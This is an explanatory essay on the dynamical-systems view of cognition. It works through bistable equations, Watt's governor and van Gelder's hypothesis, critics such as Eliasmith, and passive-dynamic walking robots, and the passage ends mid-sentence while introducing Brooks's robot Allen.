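# The dynamical-systems view of intelligence: can equations of motion alone explain adaptive behaviour?

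## The claim, and the mathematics it is stated in

According to the dynamical-systems view of intelligence, a position in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, perceiving, thinking and acting are continuous changes in physical quantities in the brain, the body and their surroundings. These quantities all influence one another all the time. On this view, explaining an intelligent act means writing equations for those changes and studying what follows from them. The view developed in opposition to the one that has dominated cognitive science since its early days, that thinking is a form of computing in which the mind applies rules to symbols that stand for things in the world.

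W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of self-regulating systems), proposed in 1952 that dynamical models might account for all of cognition. According to Port's *The Dynamical Systems Hypothesis in Cognitive Science* (2002), little came of this at the time because researchers lacked the mathematical methods and computing tools to build practical models. By the 1990s they had both, and a group of psychologists, roboticists and philosophers took up the proposal again.

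Hardly anyone on either side doubts that brains are physical things whose states change according to physical law. The two sides disagree about what remains to be explained once the equations are known. Most cognitive scientists would add that the brain represents its surroundings and computes what to do about them. Some dynamicists think this addition is unnecessary, or worse, a habit carried over from thinking about computers. Giving up representation would be a large change, since most theories of memory, perception and language rely on it. Randall Beer, a roboticist and cognitive scientist sympathetic to the dynamical side, complained in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) that the early debates relied more on competing intuitions than on facts. One remedy is to study a case small enough to analyse completely.

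### One equation, worked through

A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change together over time by a rule that takes the present state to the next. Let there be just one quantity, x. It could be the voltage at a point in a circuit, or the average activity of a group of neurons. Suppose it obeys

dx/dt = x − x³ + I

The left-hand side is the rate at which x is changing. A rule like this, which gives a system's rate of change from its present state and its inputs, is an equation of motion. The state here is the current value of x. The state space, the set of all states the system could be in, is a line, and anything the system does is a path along that line. The number I is an input from outside, and it counts as a parameter as long as it stays fixed while x changes.

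When I is zero, the rate of change is x − x³, which is zero at three values of x: −1, 0 and 1. At x = 0.5 the rate is 0.375, so x rises. At x = 1.2 it is about −0.53, so x falls. From any starting point above zero, x approaches 1, and from any starting point below zero it approaches −1. Both values are attractors, states towards which the system moves from nearby and to which it returns after a small disturbance. Zero is also a resting point, but an unstable one, because any small disturbance moves x away from it towards 1 or −1.

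The slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², distinguishes the two sorts of resting point. Small displacements die away where the slope is negative and grow where it is positive. At 1 and −1 the slope is −2, so a small displacement halves about every 0.35 units of time. At 0 the slope is +1, so a small displacement grows.

As I increases slowly from 0, the lower attractor moves up from −1 and the unstable point moves down from 0 until they meet and disappear. Chen and Campbell (2020) calculate the value of I at which this happens in *Hysteresis bifurcation and application to delayed Fitzhugh-Nagumo neural systems*. The two points meet where the slope is zero, at x = −1/√3, and substituting that value into the equation gives I = 2√3/9, or about 0.385. By symmetry, the upper attractor disappears at I = −0.385. A bifurcation is a change of this kind, in the number or stability of attractors as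 a parameter passes a critical value. Between the two critical values the system has two stable states and is called bistable, and outside them it has one.

This is enough to build a memory. If x starts at −1 and I is switched from 0 to 0.3, the lower attractor shifts to about −0.79 and x follows it. However long the input lasts, x returns to −1 when it ends. If I is switched to 1 instead, the equation has a single resting state, near 1.32, and x moves towards it while the input is on. A pulse lasting one unit of time brings x only to −0.31, and x falls back when the pulse stops. Reaching zero takes about 1.4 units. A pulse of 1.5 units brings x just past zero, and from there it moves to 1 without input and stays.

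The input is zero both before the pulse and long after it, but x has moved from −1 to 1. This change records that a strong enough, long enough pulse occurred, without the system writing a symbol or looking one up.

This dependence on history is called hysteresis. *Hysteresis and Stabillity* (2020), a study of which systems can show it, simulates this same equation with an input that swings slowly back and forth. The state x jumps near an input of 0.385 on the way up and near −0.385 on the way down, so the same input between those values goes with two different states. Neuroscientists use the mechanism as a model of short-term memory. In one network described in *The mean field approach for populations of spiking neurons* (2021), neurons that excite one another can settle at either a low or a high firing rate, and a current representing a sensory signal drives the activity up. The two rates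 coexist only within a narrow range of average connection strength, between 1.16 and 1.3 in the model's units, and a memory of this sort lasts only while the parameters behind it stay in range.

### An agent and its surroundings as one system

So far the input has come from nowhere in particular. For an animal it comes from the surroundings, and what the animal does changes the surroundings in turn. In general form:

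dx/dt = A(x, s(y))

dy/dt = E(y, m(x))

Here x is the state of the agent and y the state of its surroundings. The function s gives the effect of the surroundings on the agent's senses, and m gives the effect of the agent's movements on the surroundings. Two systems are coupled when each continuously influences how the other changes. *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (Beer, 1995) proposed this framework for analysing and designing autonomous agents.

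A concrete case needs only one more line of algebra. Let the bistable equation describe a heater's switch, on when x is positive and off when x is negative, and let y be the amount by which the room falls short of a comfortable temperature:

dx/dt = x − x³ + y

dy/dt = −0.1x

With the heater on, the shortfall y shrinks, then becomes negative as the room gets too warm. Once y drops below about −0.385, the "on" state no longer exists, and x falls to the "off" state. The room cools, y rises past 0.385, the "off" state vanishes, and the heater comes on again. This cycle repeats forever.

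Neither equation could do this alone. If y is fixed, x settles down, and if x is fixed, y drifts in one direction. A single quantity that changes continuously under a constant input can never cycle, because to return it would have to pass through the same value in the opposite direction, and the rule allows only one direction at each value. Oscillation requires at least two dimensions, and chaos at least three. *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013) bases a larger argument on this theorem. It argues that if a simulated agent with a one-dimensional "brain" shows activity that no isolated one-dimensional system can produce, the explanation has to include the whole loop of brains, bodies and surroundings.

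Treating agent and surroundings as one system means taking the pair (x, y) as a single point moving in a plane, with nothing left outside to serve as an input. The quantity y, which was a parameter for the switch alone, is now a variable, and the behaviour is the path of the point. In the heater's case the attractor is a closed loop belonging to the pair. Beer argues that behaviour is a trajectory of the complete coupled system, and that one cannot properly credit it to the nervous system, the body or the environment in isolation. Psychologists have applied the scheme to people. *The dynamics of perception and action* presents a framework covering tasks such as bouncing a ball on a racquet and braking a vehicle. In this framework, attractors correspond to stable ways of doing the task, repellers (states from which the system moves away) to what the person avoids, and bifurcations to switches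 from one way of behaving to another.

None of this requires continuous time. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) couple an agent and an environment that change in discrete steps. At each step, the agent acts, the environment responds and returns a sensor value, and the agent updates its state. The states of the joint system are all pairs of an agent state and an environment state, and a single rule takes each pair to the next.

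Combining the equations of an agent and its surroundings into one system does not make the parts disappear. Where one draws the line between them is partly a matter of convention. Jaeger (2020) points out in *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"* that one can put the boundary of vision at the light-sensitive molecules of the eye or at the signals in the optic nerve. But the parts still have properties of their own. If you took the switch off the wall, it would still have the two stable states that keep the heater from flickering on and off whenever the temperature crosses the comfortable mark. So the one-system description leaves open whether anything inside the agent stands for anything outside it.

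### Representation and computation

A representation, in the sense used here, is an internal state that stands in for something else and that the system uses as a stand-in. A driver's memory of the route home is a representation because it correlates with the roads and guides the driver's turns before the roads come into view. A tree's rings correlate with its age, but they are not a representation because nothing in the tree uses them as a record of its age.

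The flipped switch's state after the pulse certainly carries information about the pulse. The definition excludes that state if nothing further depends on it, but arguably includes it if some later process uses it to respond to a pulse that is long gone. A memory without symbols may therefore still involve representations, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

The classical notion is much narrower. Port describes such a representation as a distinct data structure with a meaning, which a system can move around and transform as needed, like a word in a sentence. Port contrasts this with the pattern of activity across many units in a neural network, where no separate object is the representation. Port also notes that dynamical modellers have extended the notion further, to trajectories, cycles and attractors. Someone who denies that the brain contains representations may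 be denying only the word-like kind.

Computation has a loose sense and a strict one as well. Loosely, it is any process that turns inputs into outputs by a rule, and in that sense almost anything computes. The philosopher Tim van Gelder, the best-known advocate of the dynamical view, gives the strict sense by listing four requirements for a digital computer:

1. Its states are digital: each variable takes one of a set of discrete values, and takes it reliably.
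2. Its time is discrete, a sequence of steps in which only the order matters.
3. An algorithm, a finite set of instructions, fixes each step from the digital state alone.
4. Its states and steps have a systematic interpretation: they correspond to some subject matter, such as numbers, in a way that makes sense of what the system does.

The bistable equation as it stands meets none of the first three conditions. The variable x passes through every value between −1 and 1, time is continuous, and the outcome depends on how long a pulse lasts.

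Researchers disagree about whether the strict sense of computing is the right one for brains. Jaeger surveys formal theories of computing and finds that those starting from symbols, from probability and from dynamical systems give very different accounts of what computing is. In the classical picture, a machine takes in a problem, works on it without further input, halts and delivers an answer. Jaeger thinks this picture is unsuitable for brains, which respond to a stream of input without ever stopping, and would widen the word "computing" to cover them. A dynamicist could then say that the brain computes without giving up any part of the dynamical view. When dynamicists deny that cognition is computation, they usually mean digital computation.

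The dynamical view was developed in opposition to the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Newell and Simon proposed in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They defined a physical symbol system as a machine containing physical patterns, called symbols, that combine into larger expressions, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. Newell and Simon proposed that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system,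 and by "sufficient" that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. They presented this as an empirical hypothesis that might be false, comparable to the doctrine that living things consist of cells. It shaped research on problem solving, and Noam Chomsky's linguistics, which treats sentences as structures built by rules from discrete symbols, belongs to the same tradition. The dynamical view most directly denies that general intelligence requires a physical symbol system.

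### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Intelligence is a dynamical system" can mean at least three things. The weakest is the physical claim that the laws of physics, applied to the full state of a brain, a body and their surroundings, fix everything the agent does. A stronger one is the modelling claim that dynamical models are the best way to understand intelligent behaviour. The variables of such models need not be those of physics. They might be the relative timing of two moving fingers, or the strength of a preference. The strongest, which could be called the no-extras claim, adds that these models are enough, so an explanation of behaviour need not mention representation or computation.

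The physical claim is not very informative, because it is equally true of a pocket calculator. Port points out that every real computer is a dynamical system, with voltages that vary continuously in continuous time, and that hardware engineers give each binary cell strong attractors so that it settles into 0 or 1 before the next tick of the clock. The bistable equation is an idealised version of such a cell. If we label x near −1 as "0" and x near 1 as "1", and read x only at the ticks, we can treat the continuous quantity as a bit.

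Suppose the calculator adds 7 and 5. Its cells hold 0111 and 0101, the circuit runs, other cells settle into 1100, and the display shows 12. Someone with the circuit's equations could in principle have predicted every voltage. The calculator also meets all four of van Gelder's requirements: its cells are digital, its clock makes time discrete, its wiring carries out an algorithm for addition, and its states correspond systematically to numbers. So the physical claim is true here and the no-extras claim is false. If the designer had connected one wire wrongly and the display showed 14, the voltages would still obey their equations, which have no concept of error. To say that the calculator got the sum wrong, one has to say that its states stand for numbers and that its job is to add them.

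A dynamicist has a fair reply, which is that the job comes from the people who designed and use the calculator, and that brains had no designer. That is right, and the example does not make brains into calculators. What it blocks is an inference. One cannot get from "physics fixes everything this thing does" to "this thing does not compute". Newell and Simon would have agreed with the premise, since by "physical" they meant among other things that symbol systems obey the laws of physics. (There is a related argument that someone who predicted behaviour particle by particle would miss real patterns in it, and it deserves separate treatment.)

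Calling the mind a dynamical system also explains little by itself. The formal definition that Beer uses requires only a set of times, a set of states and a rule that takes an earlier state to a later one, so it includes Turing machines, the abstract model of a digital computer. In a later essay, *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer concludes that the bare mathematical idea is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. Port uses a tighter definition, which excludes some systems by requiring the variables to be quantities that change simultaneously, in real time, under one another's influence.

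The modelling claim has content, and it can be true while the no-extras claim is false. A dynamical model is plainly a good way to understand the network that holds a memory by staying at a high firing rate, because it explains the two stable states and how they disappear when the connections become too weak. But if the rest of the brain uses the high rate as a stand-in for a stimulus that has gone, then by the definition given above the network contains a representation, which is the attractor. Van Gelder allows for representations of this kind, but he also gives the governor of a steam engine as an example of a device that regulates well without any.

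Port holds roughly this middle position, arguing that most cognition can't be satisfactorily explained in computational terms. Even symbolic thought, Port thinks, will eventually need an account of how it happens in continuous time. But Port considers the dynamical hypothesis compatible with ordered operations on discrete symbols, and admits that people doing long division seem to carry out such operations. In 2002, nobody understood how a neurally plausible dynamical model could do the same.

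## Van Gelder's dynamical hypothesis

Newell and Simon gave two reasons for believing that intelligence requires a physical symbol system: programs built on the idea were succeeding, and nobody had proposed a specific alternative. Van Gelder set out to provide one in his 1995 article *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, starting from an example in eighteenth-century engineering.

Steam engines of that period drove spinning machinery through a heavy flywheel. The flywheel had to turn at a constant speed although the workload and the boiler pressure kept changing. The best way to control its speed was to adjust the throttle valve that let steam into the pistons, so something had to keep turning the valve by the right amount.

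### Two governors

One solution is a device that works through a cycle. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, gives the steps that van Gelder imagined for it in an early version of the argument:

1. Measure the flywheel's speed.
2. Compare that with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate how far it should change, calculate the valve adjustment that would change it by that much, and make the adjustment.
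4. Go back to step 1.

This device needs a speedometer, a pressure gauge, units that calculate, a motor for the valve, and an executive that keeps the operations in order. Each part does one job and passes its result to the next as a number standing for a speed or a pressure. Van Gelder calls this arrangement homuncular, after the idea of little people inside the head, each with a task.

James Watt's governor has no such parts. A vertical spindle linked to the flywheel turns faster when the engine does. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at the end. When the spindle speeds up, the balls swing out and up, and a linkage from the arms closes the valve. When the spindle slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

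If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω the speed of the engine, the arms obey

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here n is a gearing constant (so nω is the speed of the spindle), g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r measures friction at the hinges. The rotation throws the arms outwards (the first term), gravity pulls them down (the second), and friction opposes their movement (the third).

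The arms are at rest when their velocity and acceleration are both zero, which, after dividing by sin θ, gives cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). For arms 0.3 metres long and a spindle turning at 8 radians per second, or about 76 turns a minute, the resting angle is about 59 degrees. At 7 radians per second it is about 48 degrees. Below about 5.7 radians per second the equation has no solution, and the arms hang straight down. That speed is a bifurcation point. Above it, hanging straight down is unstable and a raised position is the attractor.

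Suppose a heavier load slows the spindle from 8 to 7 radians per second while the arms are still at 59 degrees. Gravity now outweighs the outward throw, and the arms start to fall with an acceleration of about 6.6 radians per second squared. As they fall, the valve opens, the engine speeds up, and the resting angle rises again. The arms and the engine are coupled. The arm equation treats the spindle speed ω as a parameter, but ω also changes according to its own equation, which van Gelder gives only in outline and in which the valve setting is the parameter.

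Under the heavier load, the engine settles slightly below its old speed, because the valve stays wider open only if the arms hang lower, and the arms hang lower only if the spindle turns more slowly. The new speed follows from the lengths and linkages that the builder chose, and no part of the device calculates it.

### The argument from the governor

Van Gelder's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

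1. The measuring and comparing governor does its job by computing. It contains representations of speed and pressure, operations on them, a repeating sequence of stages, and specialised parts that pass the representations along.
2. Watt's governor does the same job and has none of these features.
3. A system can therefore perform a task without computing, even if computing is an obvious way to perform it.
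4. Thinking animals resemble governors in one important respect, which is that they have to keep responding to surroundings that change while they respond.
5. Cognitive systems may therefore be more like Watt's governor than like a Turing machine.

In 1995 van Gelder concluded only that cognitive systems may be dynamical systems. He claimed to have described a viable alternative to the computational view, and left it to further research to find out whether it was true.

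Van Gelder's argument depends mainly on the claim that Watt's governor has none of the computational features. He supports it by looking for separate steps in how the governor works. Computing, in his sense, means manipulating representations, so a computing device must have representations and distinct occasions on which it manipulates them. In the governor, the spindle acts on the arms at every instant, and at the same time the arms act on the valve, the valve on the engine and the engine on the spindle, so there is no point at which measuring stops and comparing begins. One could divide the arms' fall from 59 degrees into ten stages or a thousand, but the divisions would be arbitrary, since the same equation applies throughout.

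Van Gelder also makes the more contested claim that the arm angle does not represent the engine's speed. Wheeler, who sympathises with the dynamical side, lists five differences van Gelder sees between the two governors and shows that many of them depend on this claim. Without representations there is nothing to compute with and nothing for specialised parts to pass to one another, and an algorithm is no longer the natural way to describe the device.

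Regardless of that point, the two governors differ in timing. The computational governor must carry out its steps in the right order, but the steps can take any length of time as long as the cycle finishes before the engine's speed has strayed too far. The timing of Watt's arms is not flexible in this way, because their movement is tied to the engine's speed from moment to moment.

A calculator's voltages also change smoothly, yet it computes, so smooth change alone is weaker evidence against computation than van Gelder's argument might suggest. Van Gelder needs the stronger claim that no description in discrete steps captures how the governor works at any level. This seems right for the governor, since the flow of steam depends on exactly how high the arms are.

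Wheeler also considers the complaint that van Gelder made his computational governor needlessly complicated so that it would compare badly with Watt's. A simpler one might do without the pressure gauge. Wheeler answers that it would still measure, calculate and act at separate moments. Even a governor that looks up stored answers in a table instead of calculating them goes through that cycle.

### What counts as a dynamical system

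Like the governor, a Turing machine is a dynamical system in the broad mathematical sense. Van Gelder had accepted this in *The Proper Treatment of Cognition* (1992), drawing on a doctoral dissertation by Marco Giunti. The machine's state consists of the symbols on its tape, the position of its head and the head's internal state, and its table of instructions is a rule that takes each state to the next. But any one change depends on only two of these variables and affects at most three, so it is natural to think of the machine as following instructions and unhelpful to think of it as moving through a space. Van Gelder concluded that the important contrast was between different kinds of dynamical system.

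By 1995 he and Port had taken a stronger position. *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* quotes them calling dynamical and computational systems "fundamentally different kinds of systems". That claim requires a narrower definition, which van Gelder provided in 1998 in a longer statement of the hypothesis.

In 1998, van Gelder defined a system as dynamical to the extent that it is quantitative, meaning that there are distances between its states, or between moments in time, and its behaviour depends systematically on those distances. The governor easily meets this definition. When the spindle turns at 7 radians per second, arms one degree above their resting angle accelerate downwards at about 0.5 radians per second squared, while arms 11 degrees above it accelerate at about 6.6. Van Gelder counts a system as dynamical in a deeper sense if its behaviour also depends on amounts of elapsed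 time, and deeper still if its rates of change depend on its current rates of change. The governor belongs to this last group because of friction.

A typical Turing machine fails the test. The symbols on its tape differ, but no two are closer than any others in a way that affects what the machine does. Its steps have an order, but their duration does not matter. Van Gelder remarks that names from the New York telephone directory would label the steps as well as numbers do.

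The hypothesis has two parts. The nature hypothesis is that every kind of cognitive performance by a natural agent is the behaviour of some quantitative system made up of the agent's properties at the highest relevant level of causal organisation. The knowledge hypothesis is that cognitive science can and should understand these performances through dynamical models and the mathematics of dynamical systems. It should also adopt a general outlook in which change matters more than state, and timing more than order. The nature hypothesis could be true and the knowledge hypothesis false if minds were dynamical systems too complicated for anyone to understand in that way.

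Dynamical researchers use computers differently from classical cognitive scientists. A researcher who simulates the governor on a laptop treats the equation as the model and uses the laptop to work out its consequences, without supposing that the laptop resembles a governor. A classical researcher treats the program itself as the model, assuming that the mind is the same kind of system as a computer.

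Borrowing the vocabulary of dynamics is not enough to make a model. *The third contender* (Eliasmith, 1996) describes psychologists who identified mathematical chaos with anxiety, creativity or destructiveness. Van Gelder agrees that dynamics done badly is little more than hand-waving.

Van Gelder's hypothesis concerns dynamical systems at the highest relevant level, where the variables are usually large-scale rather than neural. An agent's properties make up many such systems at once, as many as its different kinds of performance require. Some variables may even lie outside the agent. A model of walking, for example, may include the pattern of light that streams past the walker's eyes.

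Van Gelder's hypothesis is also restricted to natural agents, meaning people and other animals that evolved. He takes no position on whether a digital computer could think, so a thinking computer would not refute him. Newell and Simon's hypothesis covered machines as well.

### "Everything is a dynamical system"

Van Gelder uses these distinctions to answer the objection that his hypothesis is trivially true. He grants that everything may be a dynamical system at some level. A Macintosh, for example, is one at the level of its circuits. But at the level that explains how it calculates someone's taxes, it is a digital computer, so the nature hypothesis would be false of it. The orthodox view is that people are like the Macintosh in this respect, and van Gelder denies it, so the two sides have a real disagreement. He adds that if the knowledge hypothesis were trivially true, cognitive science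 would have been finished long ago.

This answers the charge of triviality, but much now depends on which level of an agent counts as "relevant", and the definition of a dynamical system doesn't specify that. If the best explanation of how someone adds 7 and 5 in their head involves symbols for the two numbers, the highest relevant level is digital, whatever the neurons are doing. Van Gelder accepts that mental arithmetic would be an exception if it were symbol manipulation inside the head. He warns against concluding that it is from how it feels, since a person can imagine the Eiffel Tower without having a picture of it in their head. He leaves the question to whichever models turn out best.

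Some readers reject the contrast. *Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, a set of notes by a writer trained in nonlinear dynamics, calls the idea of a categorical opposition between dynamics and computation "deeply misguided". Van Gelder allows that dynamical systems can compute, though not in the way digital computers do.

### Four arguments in its favour

Van Gelder gives four general arguments for the hypothesis and presents none of them as conclusive. The first is that dynamics has successfully described phenomena elsewhere in science, from quantum mechanics to cosmology. He admits that this counts for little alone, because cognition differs from planets and particles in important ways. The argument is stronger if there are also successful dynamical models of cognition, and he thought there were already a fair number.

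Van Gelder puts most weight on the fact that cognition happens in real time. A spoken sentence exists only as it unfolds, and someone catching a ball has to close their hand at the right moment. Classical models give the order of mental states but not how long each one takes, while dynamics describes change in time directly. Eliasmith accepts that a good model of cognition can't ignore time, but denies that only dynamicists attend to it. Connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple neuron-like units, had already built convincing models of rhythmic movements such as swimming.

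*The Place of Time in Cognition* argues that the two sides disagree about what psychology should explain and whether physically different systems could have the same thought, but not fundamentally about time. This seems right for at least some cases. A researcher can reasonably ignore millisecond timing when studying why people accept a bad argument, but not when studying why a batter swings late.

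The argument from embeddedness is that cognition takes place in a nervous system, a body and an environment, and if all of these are dynamical, a dynamical account of cognition will connect with them more easily than a symbolic one would. That is a reason to try the dynamical account first, but different kinds of systems can work together well. For example, a digital autopilot can land an airliner, whose motion is continuous.

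Finally, nobody assembles a brain, so its structure has to arise and maintain itself. Van Gelder argues that this kind of self-organisation appears to require many parts that act on one another simultaneously, and dynamics is the main mathematical framework for such systems. But a mechanism can work very differently from the process that produced it, and natural processes can evidently produce mechanisms that work in discrete steps. Cells, for example, read genes in three-letter units, using a nearly universal code that nobody designed.

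### Decision field theory

Van Gelder's example of a dynamical model of thought is decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and Jim Townsend published in 1993. On a classical account, a person choosing between actions represents the possible outcomes, estimates how likely and how valuable each one is, and calculates which action is best. Busemeyer and Townsend instead describe a process that develops over time, in which the decision maker weights each action's possible gains and losses by how much attention they receive. The weighted result is the action's valence, its anticipated value at that moment. Valences add up over time into a preference for each action, and the person acts when a preference crosses a threshold.

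In a simplified version, suppose someone is considering a bet. Each time they attend to the possible win, their preference moves one unit towards accepting, and each time they attend to the possible loss, it moves one unit towards refusing. Their attention falls on the win 55% of the time. If the thresholds are three units either side of neutral, they accept the bet about 65% of the time, after an average of about nine moves. If the thresholds are ten units away, they accept about 88% of the time, after an average of about 76 moves.

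The same process therefore produces both the choice and the time it takes. If time pressure lowers the threshold, it also makes choices less consistent. A rule that multiplied each value by its probability would always select the same option and would not predict how long the decision takes. Busemeyer and Townsend claimed that their full theory predicts people's decisions better than any model of this "static-deterministic" kind.

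Decision field theory is clearly quantitative in van Gelder's sense, because what happens next depends on how far the preference is from the threshold. But it is much less like the governor in that its valences are anticipated gains and losses. Since these outcomes have not happened yet, it is natural to read the valences as standing for them. If that reading is right, the theory supports the modelling claim but not the no-extras claim.

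### Eliasmith's objections

In *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, Eliasmith (1997) criticised the two main examples in van Gelder's 1995 article, which were the governor and motivational oscillatory theory, a close relative of decision field theory. Van Gelder had suggested that minds might be more relevantly similar to the governor than to a Turing machine. Eliasmith objected that the governor cannot do for dynamicists what the Turing machine does for their opponents. The Turing machine mathematically defines a class of systems that have been proved equivalent, whereas the governor is one physical device, and nothing about it determines which other systems are relevantly similar to it.

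The governor is also not a building block for models of the mind, as the neuron-like unit is for connectionists, and van Gelder rejected that role for it. Eliasmith concludes that the governor can only be an analogy, and that its lessons were already familiar. Connectionists had long argued that very different systems can perform the same task, and many already thought of the mind as dynamical.

Motivational oscillatory theory uses linked equations for motivation, preference, consumption and movement towards a desired object to describe recurring behaviour such as regular eating. Van Gelder offered it as evidence that dynamical models can handle high-level thought, such as choosing between options that each have drawbacks. Eliasmith replied that every living thing gets hungry, so a good model of eating is weak evidence that such models can explain difficult personal decisions.

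Beer thinks the mathematical idea alone is too weak to be a theory, and also doubts that there is a single dynamical hypothesis to test, because dynamical work in cognitive science is too varied. Beer instead proposes a more specific framework that combines dynamics with research on bodies, environments and living organisms.

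## The embodied case: behaviour produced by body and surroundings

Watt's governor holds an engine near a steady speed because of the length of its arms and the shape of its linkage. According to the embodied approach to cognition, much animal behaviour has a similar explanation. Behaviour that looks like the result of calculation in the brain may come largely from the animal's build and surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* distinguishes several claims made under this name. The one nearest to van Gelder's is that cognitive science should replace symbols, representation and inference with concepts better suited to agents with bodies.

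Robots supply much of the evidence, because an engineer can take the controller out of a robot and see what it still does.

### Walking down a slope

A conventional walking robot has a computer that specifies the angle of every joint at every moment, and motors that hold the joints to those angles. Tad McGeer, an aeronautical engineer, went to the other extreme. McGeer (1990), in *Passive Dynamic Walking*, described a machine made of stiff legs with curved feet and a hinge at the hip. Someone starts it by hand at the top of a shallow ramp, and after a few steps it settles into a steady walk. Gravity and the inertia of the legs produce the gait. (Small motors did lift the feet clear of the ground in mid-swing, since a stiff leg can't shorten itself. McGeer calculated that freely swinging knees could do this instead.)

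McGeer explains the physics with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls on its spokes. Each time a spoke lands, the collision takes a fixed share of the wheel's energy of motion. Suppose all the weight is at the hub and neighbouring spokes are 0.6 radians apart, about the angle between a person's legs at the end of a step. The wheel then keeps 68% of its energy at each landing. Between landings it rolls downhill and gains an amount G. If E is the energy just after one landing, the energy just after the next is

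E′ = 0.68 (E + G)

The motion repeats when E′ equals E, which happens at about 2.1G. A wheel that starts with 4G has 3.4G after one step, then 3.0G, then 2.7G. A wheel that starts with 1.5G goes to 1.7G, then 1.8G. As long as the slope is steep enough to carry the wheel over the top of each spoke, the wheel approaches the same speed whether it starts fast or slow. No part of the wheel measures its speed. Above that speed, it loses more energy at each collision than it gains from the slope, and below it, it loses less.

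The two-legged machine needs three numbers to describe the start of a step: the angle of the legs and the speed of each leg. McGeer's equations turn these into the three numbers for the next step. In a steady gait, every step starts with the same three values, so the legs trace a closed loop through state space. The loop is a limit cycle if the system returns to it after a disturbance. Riley and Holden (2012), in *Dynamics of cognition*, describe a limit cycle as a balance between the energy a system loses and the energy it takes in. The machine loses energy when its feet hit the ground and regains it by walking down the slope.

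McGeer tested whether the loop is stable by calculating how a small disturbance changes from one step to the next. Any such disturbance is a mixture of three patterns, and each step multiplies each pattern by a fixed factor. On a slope of 2.5%, the factors were 0.70, −0.05 and −0.83. All are smaller than 1 in size, so all three patterns die out. The first is walking too fast or too slowly, which fades much as it does in the wheel. The second, a wrongly timed swing of the free leg, is almost gone after one step. The third is a mismatch between step length and speed. Its factor is negative, so the steps are alternately too long and too short, and about 40% of the error is left after five steps.

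The attractor draws in only motions that are already close to the walking gait. If you stood the machine upright and let go, it would fall over. Many walkers of this type tolerate an error of only a few per cent in the starting speed of the supporting leg. They can typically withstand a push only about a quarter as strong as the one needed to topple the same machine with its legs locked apart. Within those limits, though, the motion itself is stable. Michael Coleman and Andy Ruina built a two-legged toy that falls over in every standing position yet walks stably downhill (*An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still*, 1997). Their simulations had not predicted that its walking would be stable.

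### Adding a little power

Gravity powers passive walkers down a slope but supplies no energy on level ground, where people also walk. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three machines of the passive type that walk on level ground with small added sources of power.

The Cornell biped has knees, arms and a hip that swings freely. When switches under the left foot detect that it is about to land, a spring extends the right ankle and pushes the robot forward. A motor then slowly rewinds the spring, and the next step repeats the sequence with the legs swapped. The program has 68 lines of code, and its sensors take in about seven bits of information from the ground per step. The Delft biped uses artificial muscles at the hip and about 30 lines of code. Its ankles work like the axles of a skateboard, so leaning to one side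 steers the robot that way and helps stop the fall.

Engineers compare walkers of different sizes by their cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by the weight and the distance travelled. The energy counted can be either all the energy the walker consumes or only the mechanical work its muscles or motors do.

| Walker | All energy | Mechanical work only |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |
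| Cornell biped | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft biped | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT biped | 10.5 | at least 0.02 |
| Honda's Asimo | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Asimo, then among the most advanced humanoid robots, controlled every joint angle continuously. The figures for its energy use are rough. In an earlier draft, *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys*, Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2004) calculated its total energy use from its weight, its battery and its reported half hour of walking. They then estimated its mechanical energy use by guessing that half the electrical energy became mechanical work. By that estimate, Asimo used about 29 times as much mechanical energy as the Cornell biped per unit of weight and distance, so even if the guess were wrong by a factor of two or three, a large gap would remain.

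Measured by total energy, however, the Delft and MIT robots were less efficient than Asimo. The Delft robot lost most of its energy in reducing the pressure of its gas supply, and the MIT robot carried a 700-megahertz computer on a body weighing less than three kilograms. So the evidence that a good body lets a robot walk with little energy comes from the mechanical figures and from the Cornell robot, which was designed specifically to save energy.

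The Cornell robot was also unreliable. Even when best tuned, it walked on only about 30% of attempts, and it could only walk forwards. Still, it showed that a machine with almost no sensing and a tiny program can walk with a human-like gait at a human-like energy cost. Collins and colleagues infer that steady human walking "might require only simple control as well". This is a reasonable guess about people, though not a measurement of them. McGeer had already found one difference between his own walking and a passive walker's. When he stood on a ledge and let a leg dangle, it took about 1.4 seconds to swing back and forth. A passive walker with that leg would take a step in about 0.9 seconds, but McGeer's actual steps took 0.50 to 0.55 seconds, so something besides gravity was moving the leg.

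The Cornell robot's controller is a digital program that moves between a few discrete states, so it is a small computer by van Gelder's own criteria. The robot therefore supports the claim that the body's mechanics produce much of the walking motion, but not the claim that walking involves no computation.

### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a similar argument about navigation. Shakey, a robot built at the Stanford Research Institute between 1966 and 1972, used a camera image to build a symbolic model of the room, planned its actions in the model, and then carried them out. Some of its tasks took days, even in a room arranged to make the images easy to process. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that building the model was a mistake, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot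 only has to sense the right parts of it often enough.

Brooks therefore built robots in layers, each of which connects sensing to action by itself. His first robot, Allen, had three:

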